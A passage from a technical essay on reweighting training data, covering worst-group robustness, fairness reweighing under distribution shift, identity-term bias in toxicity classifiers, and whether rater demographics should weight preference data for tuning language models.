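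*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for maximum-margin classifiers when the data has heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). A larger group tends to contain more extreme examples, and the examples nearest the boundary determine the boundary's position. Making the groups the same size removes this imbalance.

Upweighting by resampling can resemble subsampling if training stops early. Idrissi and colleagues calculated that their best upweighted CelebA model saw only 44% of the majority examples in what they counted as about three epochs of training. Upweighting may therefore help partly because the model never sees some of the majority data.

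### Retraining only the last layer

Discarding most of the data does less harm if the developer does it only at the end of training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on all the data without weighting the examples, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small, balanced set of held-out examples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy on CivilComments fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

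Retraining the last layer works because the network often learns the relevant features even when it makes little use of them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on data where the background matched the bird in every image. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. Retraining changes how much the model relies on each feature, and regularization keeps this small layer from memorizing the new examples.

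Retraining only the last layer fails if its inputs lack the relevant features. This happened in a harder test where the task was to tell cars from trucks, but a simple digit always predicted the label. The last layer's inputs no longer carried enough information about the vehicles. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) addressed this problem by retraining a classifier on features from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

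These benchmarks test a real but narrow shift, in which the proportions of the groups change but every group appears in training and the correct labels stay the same. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a wider shift, but their correction mostly addressed the change in backgrounds they had designed it for. Retraining the last layer on images with random backgrounds helped when they placed the objects on paintings, but only slightly on a dataset where the style of the whole image differed.

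### What carries over to language models

All the experiments above train classifiers, most for many epochs. Large language models often train on most documents only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorize them. The same opening words can also continue in many ways, so no model can predict every next token with certainty. Increasing the weight of stories in which an AI behaves well raises the probability of their continuations at the expense of others. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) note that trade-offs between losses arise naturally in generative models. Weights should therefore have a lasting effect in pretraining.

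It is less clear whether weights matter in fine-tuning, because the datasets are small and developers may train on them more than once. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights would therefore still have an effect in an ordinary run, though its size would depend on when training stopped. For example, a weight on refusals that works well after one epoch could be too weak after ten.

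In preference tuning, weights keep their effect when raters disagree about the same pair of answers, since no single score can match both sides. But many datasets have only one label for each pair. A large reward model could then memorize every choice, even if one rater prefers a religious reply and another prefers a secular reply to a slightly different message. Weights could fade as they do in classifiers, because the reward model loss and the DPO loss have the same exponential tail. Collecting several judgments of the same pair would prevent this by capturing the disagreement in the data.

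Discarding raters avoids the fading but loses information. With 990 raters from group A and 10 from group B, balancing the groups by subsampling leaves 20 raters, whereas weighting gives an effective sample size of about 40. Subsampling may still be the better choice if the model would otherwise memorize the labels, but not if it has to compromise between raters anyway. The training loss gives some indication of which case applies. If it is close to zero for every group, larger weights will probably do little, and the developer would do better to stop training earlier, regularize more or change which examples the model sees.

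## Fairness rebalancing when the population changes

Group weights can correct for having too many or too few people from a group in a dataset. Fairness researchers also use them when the labels favor one group, as in hiring records from a company that preferred men. The aim is a model that gives both groups good outcomes at similar rates. Whether the model still does so in a new population depends partly on why the labels differed between groups, and the labels alone aren't enough to determine that.

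### Weights that separate group from label

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed a method they call reweighing. An example from group $s$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}.$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose an employer has records on 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, with a positive label for those it considered suitable.

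| Group and label | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| A, negative | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| B, positive | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B, negative | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |

Before weighting, 67% of group A and 25% of group B have positive labels. After weighting, 50% of each group does. The weights are mild, so the effective sample size is still about 83.

Deleting the group column is simpler but often does little. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. It predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and 16.7 without it. Other columns, such as whether someone is a husband or a wife, still revealed a person's sex. On Dutch census data, removing the column cut the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9.

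One of the resampling methods tested, which duplicates or removes the most borderline cases first, cut the decision tree's gap on the US data to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Every test used held-out parts of the same dataset as the training data, so none involved a deployment shift.

Reweighing is equivalent to importance weighting for a target population where half of each group is suitable and suitable people in each group have the same features as before. To see what happens with other target populations, suppose 70% of suitable applicants and 30% of unsuitable ones pass a work test, in both groups. The model's inputs include the test result and reveal the applicant's group, and it accepts anyone whose estimated chance of being suitable is above 50%. Without weights, it estimates a 44% chance that a group B applicant who passes is suitable, so it rejects everyone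 in group B. With weights, the estimate is 70%, so it accepts everyone in group B who passes.

| Share of B truly suitable at deployment | Accuracy on B without weights | Accuracy on B with weights | Share of accepted B applicants who are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 70% | 21% |
| 25% | 75% | 70% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 84% |

The weights improve accuracy on group B only if more than 30% of its members are truly suitable at deployment. The estimate of 70% is correct only if that share is exactly half. A developer who knew the share would be 10% should instead weight B's positive examples at 0.4 and its negative examples at 1.2, which is almost the opposite correction.

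### Why one group has fewer positive labels

B's 10 positive and 30 negative labels could have arisen in several ways. They may be accurate, in which case reweighing gives up some accuracy for more equal outcomes. Kamiran and Calders accept that some differences have a legitimate explanation. For example, an insurer might refuse drivers with several past accidents, even if this excludes more men than women.

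Records may also be missing. Suppose group B really had 30 suitable and 30 unsuitable applicants, but the employer lost the records of two-thirds of the suitable ones. Reweighing then restores B's true rate of 50%, but it also lowers A's rate from 67% to 50%, because it preserves the overall rate rather than each group's own.

The employer may instead have judged people wrongly. Suppose 20 of the 40 people in group B were suitable, but the employer recorded half of those 20 as unsuitable. Reweighing still brings the rate of positive labels to 50%, but the 30 people with negative labels now include 10 suitable ones, 7 of whom passed the test. The weighted estimate of the chance that a B applicant who passes is suitable is therefore 62%, lower than the correct 70%.

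When training data has missing records or wrong labels, enforcing fairness on it can improve accuracy on the target population, if the developer picks a suitable definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires the model to accept the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to accept the same share of each group's suitable members, and equalized odds adds the same requirement for unsuitable members. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn, 2023) summarizes a proof by Blum and Stangl that, in their model of both biases, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is also the most accurate one on unbiased data. If the only problem is missing records, equalized odds works too, but demographic parity doesn't.

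The example helps explain why. When the employer loses suitable people's records at random, 7 of the remaining 10 passed the test, the same share as the original 21 of 30. But the share of all B applicants who passed falls from 30 of 60 to 16 of 40, so under demographic parity a gap in the records looks like a gap in the model's decisions. When the employer mislabels people instead, the share of "unsuitable" B applicants who pass rises from 30% to 43%, which distorts equalized odds. Equal opportunity is unaffected in both cases if the lost or mislabeled people are a random sample of the suitable ones. If the employer mostly lost the records of suitable people who failed the test, equal opportunity would be misleading too.

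Sharma and colleagues tested a range of fairness methods under these conditions, using four standard datasets and a synthetic one. They removed up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive or negative examples from the training data, or flipped up to 90% of that group's positive labels. They left the test data unchanged, which created a real, though artificial, shift between training and testing. Reweighing was among the few methods whose accuracy and fairness stayed stable. Many others varied so much that plain logistic regression trained on unbiased data often beat them on both measures. On data about criminal reoffending, however, two other stable methods, one of which adjusts the weights during training, were fairer than reweighing.

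They also proved that the reweighed loss on the biased data is always between $\alpha^2/4$ and $4/\alpha$ times the ordinary loss on the original data, however many examples are missing. Here $\alpha$ is the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest in the original data. If the 100 applicants above were the original data, $\alpha$ would be 10/40, and the reweighed loss could be anywhere from 1/64 of the original loss to 16 times as large. The theorem rules out a complete collapse, but the experiments are much better evidence that reweighing works well in practice.

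### How far a fairness gap can grow

A developer may want to know how unfair a model could become before deploying it. Let $m_g^S$ and $m_g^T$ be the model's average predictions for group $g$ in the source and the target. The demographic parity gaps are then $\Delta_S = |m_A^S - m_B^S|$ and $\Delta_T = |m_A^T - m_B^T|$. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, use the triangle inequality to show that

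$$\Delta_T \le \Delta_S + |m_A^S - m_A^T| + |m_B^S - m_B^T|.$$

In the hiring example, the reweighed model accepts 57% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 17 points. If only 10% of group B is suitable at deployment, the model accepts 34% of B and the gap grows to 23 points, which equals the bound. If half of group B is suitable, the gap shrinks to 7 points, but the bound is 27 points because it adds the size of every change to the original gap, even when the change brings the groups closer together.

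Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, relate these changes to the size of the shift. Let $\beta_g$ be the share of group $g$ that the model accepts in the source, and let $\omega_g$ be the importance weight on features within the group. The change in the acceptance rate is the covariance between the weight and the decision. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so under covariate shift

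$$\Delta_T \le \Delta_S + \sum_g \sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\mathrm{Var}_S(\omega_g)}.$$

Suppose the share of B applicants who live in a city rises from 25% to 50%. City applicants get a weight of 2 and the others 0.67, so the variance of the weights is 1/3. With an acceptance rate of 40%, the bound allows the gap to grow by up to 28 points. The largest possible change is 20 points, which would require the model to accept every city applicant in the source.

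The bound is simpler if only the share of suitable people changes and the features of suitable and unsuitable people stay the same. Each group's acceptance rate then moves by the change in that share times the difference between the model's acceptance rates for suitable and unsuitable people. In the hiring example, that difference is 40 points, so when the share of suitable people in group B rises by 25 points, B's acceptance rate rises by 10. With a perfect classifier, it would rise by 25. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and guarantees of fairness in a new population. But a more accurate model should accept more people from a group that has become more qualified, so the trade-off comes partly from measuring fairness by demographic parity. Equal opportunity and equalized odds don't change under this kind of shift.

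Chen and colleagues then tested the bounds on about 1.6 million census records from all fifty US states between 2014 and 2018. They trained classifiers to predict incomes above $50,000, with separate thresholds for men and women, and applied each one to other states or to the same state four years later. States differed mostly in features such as race and working hours, while changes over time were mostly in the share of people with high incomes. For changes over time, the bound exceeded the actual increase in the gap but was of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the bound on demographic parity was useful only for some choices of thresholds.

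All these bounds require some estimate of how large the shift will be. Jiang and colleagues instead train a model to keep each group's average prediction stable when the model's parameters change slightly. These small changes stand in for the unknown shift. On one census dataset with an artificial shift, this reduced the gap between groups from 15.1 points to 0.4, while accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.8%. On a newer census dataset, the gap fell only from 3.5 points to 1.8, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.2%. Protecting against every small parameter change can therefore sacrifice several points of accuracy for little gain in fairness when the original gap is small.

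### Groups that are too coarse

Balancing two groups doesn't balance the subgroups within them. Suppose group B consists of 20 younger applicants, 9 with positive labels, and 20 older ones, 1 with a positive label. Under the weights above, a model that takes age as an input predicts a 71% chance of suitability for younger B applicants and 14% for older ones. Its average prediction for group B is 42%, 8 points below group A's 50%. If older people make up 80% of group B at deployment, the average falls to 25% and the gap grows to 25 points, even though neither the model nor the relation between age and suitability has changed.

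The relevant difference between training and deployment may be in the equipment rather than the people. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of machines for imaging cells. Suppose a model treats patient groups equally on images from one machine but has a 40-point gap between groups on images from another. If each group has the same mix of images from the two machines, and the second machine supplies 10% of the training images, the overall gap in training is 4 points. At a hospital where the second machine supplies 90% of the images, the gap is 36 points. The paper also cites a healthcare study in which a model that was fair by the chosen measure at one hospital was unfair at another.

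An and colleagues prove that a model that is fair for every value of a factor, such as the machine that produced an image, stays fair when only the proportions of those values change. A developer could therefore measure the gap between groups separately for each machine, even when the overall gap is small. This doesn't help with a machine that never appeared in the training data. In that case, An and colleagues suggest also training on unlabeled images from deployment. They alter these images and penalize the model when its predictions change, with more weight on the groups where it does worst.

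Developers often don't have group labels at all, perhaps because privacy law restricts collecting them. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, let a second model choose the weights. This second model sees each example's features and label, and it learns to put more weight on regions where the main model makes many errors. Each example gets the weight

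$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j},$$

where $f_i$ is the second model's score for example $i$ and $n$ is the number of examples. No example's weight falls below 1, so the main model continues to learn from all the data. In practice, the weights clustered near 1 and near 4.

Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on data about incomes, law school admissions and reoffending. It improved performance for the worst-served group on all three, and overall performance on two. They kept the second model simple because a more flexible one could single out individual outliers instead of groups. However, a simple model can find a disadvantaged group only if the group's features or labels differ from everyone else's in a simple way.

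### A changed relation between features and outcome

Reweighting by finer groups doesn't correct concept shift. Suppose the work test suits group B less well in a new city, where only 50% of B's suitable members pass instead of 70%. The reweighted model then accepts 50% of the suitable people in B and 70% of those in A, so it no longer satisfies equal opportunity.

People who assign labels can create the same problem. Kamiran and Calders describe a survey in which a different researcher visits the hospitals in each region and records whether patients seem anxious. If the researcher in Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, people there will look more anxious in the data. Reweighing by region removes this difference, which is right only if it came from the researcher and not from the patients. Preference data has the same ambiguity when different raters judge different users'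 conversations, which is another reason to have several raters judge the same answers.

Wrong labels are an even bigger problem for methods that put more weight on errors. In a synthetic test, Lahoti and colleagues' method handled underrepresented groups and different rates of positive labels well, but performed worse when labels were noisy. A mislabeled example often looks like one the model has failed to learn, so the method may increase its weight.

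### Shortcuts in toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers are probably the closest of these cases to safety training for chatbots, since both involve distinguishing harmful text from harmless text that resembles it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 10% of the comments were toxic, as in the test data, more than half of those that mentioned the word were toxic, and the classifier learned to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

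Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and looked for those that were unusually common in toxic comments. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring the share of toxic text for each of those terms down to the average. By a rough calculation from the frequencies above, "gay" alone needed about 3,200 of them. They also balanced the data by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. Otherwise, the classifier could have learned from the long harmless passages to treat these words as harmless only in long texts.

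For comparison, they trained a second classifier with 4,620 random passages from articles. They tested all the classifiers on ordinary comments and on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting each term into the same harmless and abusive templates. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one, and how much error rates varied between identity terms (lower is better).

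| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Balancing passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Variation in false positives | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Variation in false negatives | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

The balancing passages reduced the variation in false positives by 29%, while the random ones slightly increased it, so the improvement didn't come from just having more data. The improvement also carried over from encyclopedia text to short first-person statements, a modest shift in style. But most of the variation remained, and the improvement barely showed on ordinary comments.

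The templates mix all the terms together because testing each group separately can miss bias. Dixon and colleagues give an invented example in which a classifier has an AUC of 0.93 on each of three separate sets of comments, which mention tall, average and short people. On the combined data, the AUC is only 0.79, because harmless comments about short people score higher than many toxic comments about the other groups.

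The same scores can also harm different people depending on how a website uses them. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, people who use the word "gay" will find it harder to take part. If moderators review high-scoring comments first and then publish the harmless ones, those people may see their comments appear sooner than everyone else's.

Template sentences are much simpler than what people write. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced a large test set of real comments, in which people had marked the identities each comment mentioned, and used it to find further biases in public classifiers, some of them subtle.

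Balancing by identity terms also leaves other shortcuts in place. In toxicity datasets, swear words are often associated with abusive labels, so classifiers flag friendly swearing and miss politely worded insults. Features of African American English are often associated with toxic labels too, so a classifier may flag a harmless greeting in that dialect. Adding Wikipedia passages can't correct this, because they are rarely written in the dialect. A classifier could therefore do well on the template test and still wrongly flag many comments on a forum where more people write in African American English.

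## Whether demographic groups predict how people judge AI answers

Weighting raters by age, race or religion helps only if those groups judge answers differently and the raters in each group judge them as users in that group would. Weighting can still help when raters within a group disagree, but the more they disagree, the more raters the group needs.

If weighting raises a group's share of the pool by $s$, and the group's approval rate for an answer differs from everyone else's by $d$, the overall approval rate moves by $s \times d$. Raising a group's share from 20% to 50% when the gap is 10 points moves the overall rate by 3 points, which matters only when opinion is closely divided.

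### How much groups differ on safety

Most preference datasets have one rater per prompt, so it is hard to tell whether a rating reflects the rater or the prompt. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, avoided this by having 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which testers tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and race, and later dropped 19 raters for careless work. They counted a conversation as unsafe for a given rater if that rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations. A second set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

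*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation that Black and White raters judged differently. A person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. At these rates, 43% of a pool that was 80% White and 20% Black would call it unsafe. Weighting the two groups equally would raise the figure to 53%, making "unsafe" the majority label.

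Across both sets, demographics explained little of the variation in ratings beyond what individual raters and conversations explained. Homan and colleagues fitted a multilevel model with a separate term for each rater and each conversation, which explained 58.8% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%, and adding combinations of race with the other variables did not change it. These figures understate the role of demographics, because the term for each rater already includes the average effect of that person's background. Without the rater and conversation terms, the same variables explained 28.1%, or 29.7% with combinations. Those two figures overstate the role of demographics, because the largest differences were between phases, which used different raters and partly different conversations.

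Some combinations of traits did predict safety ratings. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give an answer other than "safe". A single weight for Asian women would treat both groups the same. However, the estimate for East Asian women is uncertain because the pool had only 24 East Asian raters, including men.

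Experts and the public disagreed more often. In the set of 350 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues found that trust and safety experts' label differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of cases, usually because only the experts considered the conversation unsafe. Weighting raters by demographic group can't remove this disagreement when most raters in every group say "safe".

### How much groups differ on which model they prefer

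PRISM covers a wider range of topics. Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers from a crowdwork platform. Two of the samples, with 300 people each, matched the census only on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants wrote their own prompts, so groups could differ in their ratings because they asked about different topics. Groups did choose somewhat different topics, but 84% of the clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them.

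Model rankings varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, one model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings of the top ten models, so some of the regional variation is probably noise. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places within age groups, 1.5 within political groups and 1.3 within ethnic groups.

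Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everyone. Panels of 100 American men tended to choose models that the full US sample rated lower than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 White participants chose models that did slightly better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't White. The simulation tested how a panel's makeup affects the choice among finished models, not how it affects training.

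Results from other surveys differ on which traits matter. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared groups in the World Values Survey that differed in one trait at a time, and found larger differences by country than by gender, age, education or income. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), gender, education and cultural region were the most consistent predictors of the values people wanted from AI. For example, people with graduate degrees asked for truthfulness more often and politeness less often. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found no statistically significant effect of location, language or experience on whether people preferred answers edited to reduce risk. Some of its estimated differences were large, so the study may have had too few participants to detect them.

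### Predicting one person and predicting an average

Demographics are weak predictors of how an individual will judge a text. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added group-specific layers to a model that predicts each person's toxicity labels, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members.

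Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether raters' demographics help predict their judgments, using 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They fine-tuned a language model with the kind of output layer that reward models use. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary identification number. Demographics slightly improved predictions for new texts judged by raters in the training data, and the identification number improved them much more. Neither helped for raters who were not in the training data.

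Demographics did not help the model predict the judgments of new raters, as they should have if it had learned how groups judge. The earlier gains came mostly from raters whose combination of traits was unique, so their profiles worked like identification numbers. A reward model that takes the rater's group as an input could likewise learn individuals' judgments instead of the group's when a group has few raters. A developer can check for this by testing the model on people left out of training. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

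Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analyzed DICES and two other datasets. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people judging the same item, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7%. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. However, reweighting acts on average judgments, and a trait that predicts individual judgments badly can still shift the average.

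Suppose raters split evenly on a yes-or-no question, and two groups of equal size answer yes at rates of $0.5 + d/2$ and $0.5 - d/2$. The variance between groups is $d^2/4$ and the total variance is $1/4$, so group membership explains a share $d^2$ of the variation. A share of 1.7% therefore corresponds to a gap of 13 percentage points between the groups, and 6.2% to a gap of 25 points.

A prediction that ignores the 13-point gap misses each group's average by 6.5 points, a squared error of about 0.004. The variance of one person's answer is about 0.25, large enough to hide this error. Averaging the answers of 50 people reduces the variance to 0.005, and the group difference becomes visible.

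When Wang and colleagues prompted language models to predict ratings, asking the models to reason about the rater's demographics barely changed their accuracy on individuals, from 58.7% to 58.8%, but cut the mean squared error for the population average from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of that improvement came from better estimates of how a general audience would react, not from differences between groups.

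Whether a 13-point gap justifies weighting depends on how many raters each group has. Suppose the target population is split evenly and everyone judges the same question. In the earlier pool of 800 raters from group A and 200 from group B, weighting removes a bias of about 4 points and raises the standard error from 1.6 points to 2. With 990 raters from group A and 10 from group B, weighting removes a bias of 6.4 points but raises the standard error to 8, so the unweighted average is more accurate.

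### Preferences for answers nobody was shown

All of this assumes that raters saw answers they could disagree about. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples matched to each country's population. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, either from traditional and religious values to secular ones or from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. These sets contained an answer from each end of the dimension, a balanced answer and a language model's default answer.

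In all five countries, many people preferred each combination of values, so a person's country only weakly predicts which answer they want. The 21 language models varied much less. When they answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned toward secular values and autonomy, which matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. On average, a set of four answers sampled from one model included a traditional answer 15% of the time and one that emphasized security 30% of the time. Sampling with more randomness didn't reliably help.

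Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training could teach a model each of the four values. For the prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o choose the answer that better matched a given value, such as tradition. This resembles reweighting that gives all the weight to raters who share one preference. They fine-tuned two Llama models on these choices and compared them with the originals, using GPT-4o again as the judge.

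The fine-tuned models won only slightly more often than chance with PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 models. Results were similar with answers sampled repeatedly from one Llama model. But win rates rose to about 70–90% when the researchers asked that same model to write four answers representing "diverse values". GPT-4o's labels aren't human judgments, but using the same judge throughout isolates the effect of the candidate answers.

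As in the earlier bereavement example, reweighting raters can't make up for answers they were never shown. If only 15 of 100 prompts come with a traditional answer, extra weight on traditional raters can teach the model to prefer such answers on those 15. On the other 85, it only changes which of the available answers the model prefers. Zhang and colleagues used the more varied method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, with at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts.

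Reward models may also share leanings that don't come from the mix of raters. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used seven reward models to score answers to opinion surveys. How closely the scores matched people's opinions depended mainly on the model, but the groups they matched best were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Similar base models or similar candidate answers could produce that pattern even if the developers had used different raters.

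### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some of the variation within groups comes from individuals who answer inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. PRISM showed up to four answers at once, so the other answers on the screen may explain some of these differences.

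They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Such noise makes groups look more alike than they are. If a fifth of answers were coin flips, a true gap of 16 points would appear as 13.

A developer could give inconsistent raters less weight, but this might shift the ratings as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, because the consistency measure may favor strict raters. Someone who scores every alarming prompt 100, for example, looks perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such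 weights would improve a reward model. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the difference in consistency, so demographic weights would not remove the problem.

Raters' working conditions may also affect their judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could bias many raters' choices in the same direction. They propose ways to test this but report no measurements. If they are right, demographic weights would not correct this bias, because raters in every group may work under the same conditions.

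### Weighting by values or past ratings

A developer could ask raters about their values directly instead of using demographics as a substitute. *ExpertIVS* (2026) gives some indirect support for this. Its language models predicted individuals' survey answers from written descriptions of their values, and removing demographics from the input lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite work on sexism detection by Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in which raters' attitudes toward the topic mattered more than their demographics. In Pew's polling tests, adding political and religious variables also helped, mainly for related topics.

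PRISM participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI model before their conversations, and afterward they rated how much those qualities had influenced their choice. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of ratings. Almost everyone rated factuality and helpfulness as important, so those questions can't distinguish participants. Participants disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect the user's own values.

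A person's past ratings predict their judgments better than demographics do, at least for raters the model saw in training, according to 2025 experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues that used rater identification numbers. A developer could use past ratings to set weights by having raters and a random sample of users judge the same varied answers, then weighting the raters until their choices match the users'. This is raking on judgments instead of demographics, so it doesn't need census figures. It would work only for topics similar to those in the shared set, and only if the users took the task seriously. None of these studies trained a model with raters weighted by their values or past ratings, so the case for either method still rests on how well values or past ratings predict people's answers.

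## Preference tuning with reweighted raters

Sana and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of demographic weights in preference tuning. They weighted PRISM's raters to resemble US adults, tuned language models on the reweighted ratings, and compared the models' answers with principles that a sample of the US public chose.

### A lottery over panels

Sana and colleagues' method borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lot subject to quotas. They set quotas on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and let each category miss its target share by up to 10% of that share. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 people. Many panels of that size meet them, and an algorithm assigns each panel a probability of being chosen. It makes the lowest selection probability of any rater as high as possible, then the second lowest,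 and so on. Two raters with the same recorded traits get the same probability. Like raking, the quotas match one trait at a time, so combinations of traits can still be over- or underrepresented.

A developer can use this lottery to draw one panel and train only on its members' comparisons, or can train on everyone's comparisons and weight each rater by their probability of being on the panel. As shown earlier, the two methods have the same expected objective, because each rater's weight equals the share of panels that include them.

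Sana and colleagues used DPO to tune Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in both ways. For comparison, they also tuned models on unweighted data from all participants and on data from 230 participants in PRISM's representative US sample. They trained every model for 3,538 updates, which is two passes through the full data but about 20 through the data from those 230 participants.

The test used 75 principles from an earlier project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for an AI. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter models. The last column shows how many of the other four answers each model's answer beat, on average.

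| Training data | Pairs | Raters | Passes through the data | Relative change in parameters | Answers beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | – | – | 1.49 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 57,750 | 1,394 | 2 | 0.240% | 1.93 |
| Everyone, weighted | 57,750 | 1,394 | 2 | 0.235% | 2.01 |
| Representative US sample | 9,541 | 230 | 12 | 0.291% | 2.12 |
| One panel | 5,737 | 145 | 20 | 0.275% | 2.46 |

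In direct comparisons, the weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, and the panel model beat it 61.8% of the time. The panel model also beat the one trained on the representative US sample 57.6% of the time.

### Why equal expected objectives gave unequal models

For any fixed model, the two objectives are equal on average over panel draws, but training on one panel doesn't minimize that average. Suppose the lottery has two equally likely panels, and 90% of one panel but 30% of the other prefer answer X to answer Y. Weighted training on everyone uses the combined rate of 60% and puts X's score 0.41 above Y's. Training on a single panel puts it either 2.20 above or 0.85 below, depending on which panel is drawn.

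Sana and colleagues drew one panel for their main experiments. The confidence interval for their 61.8% result (60.2% to 63.4%) covers only variation in the questions and rankings, not in which 145 people the lottery picks. Another panel could have done noticeably better or worse.

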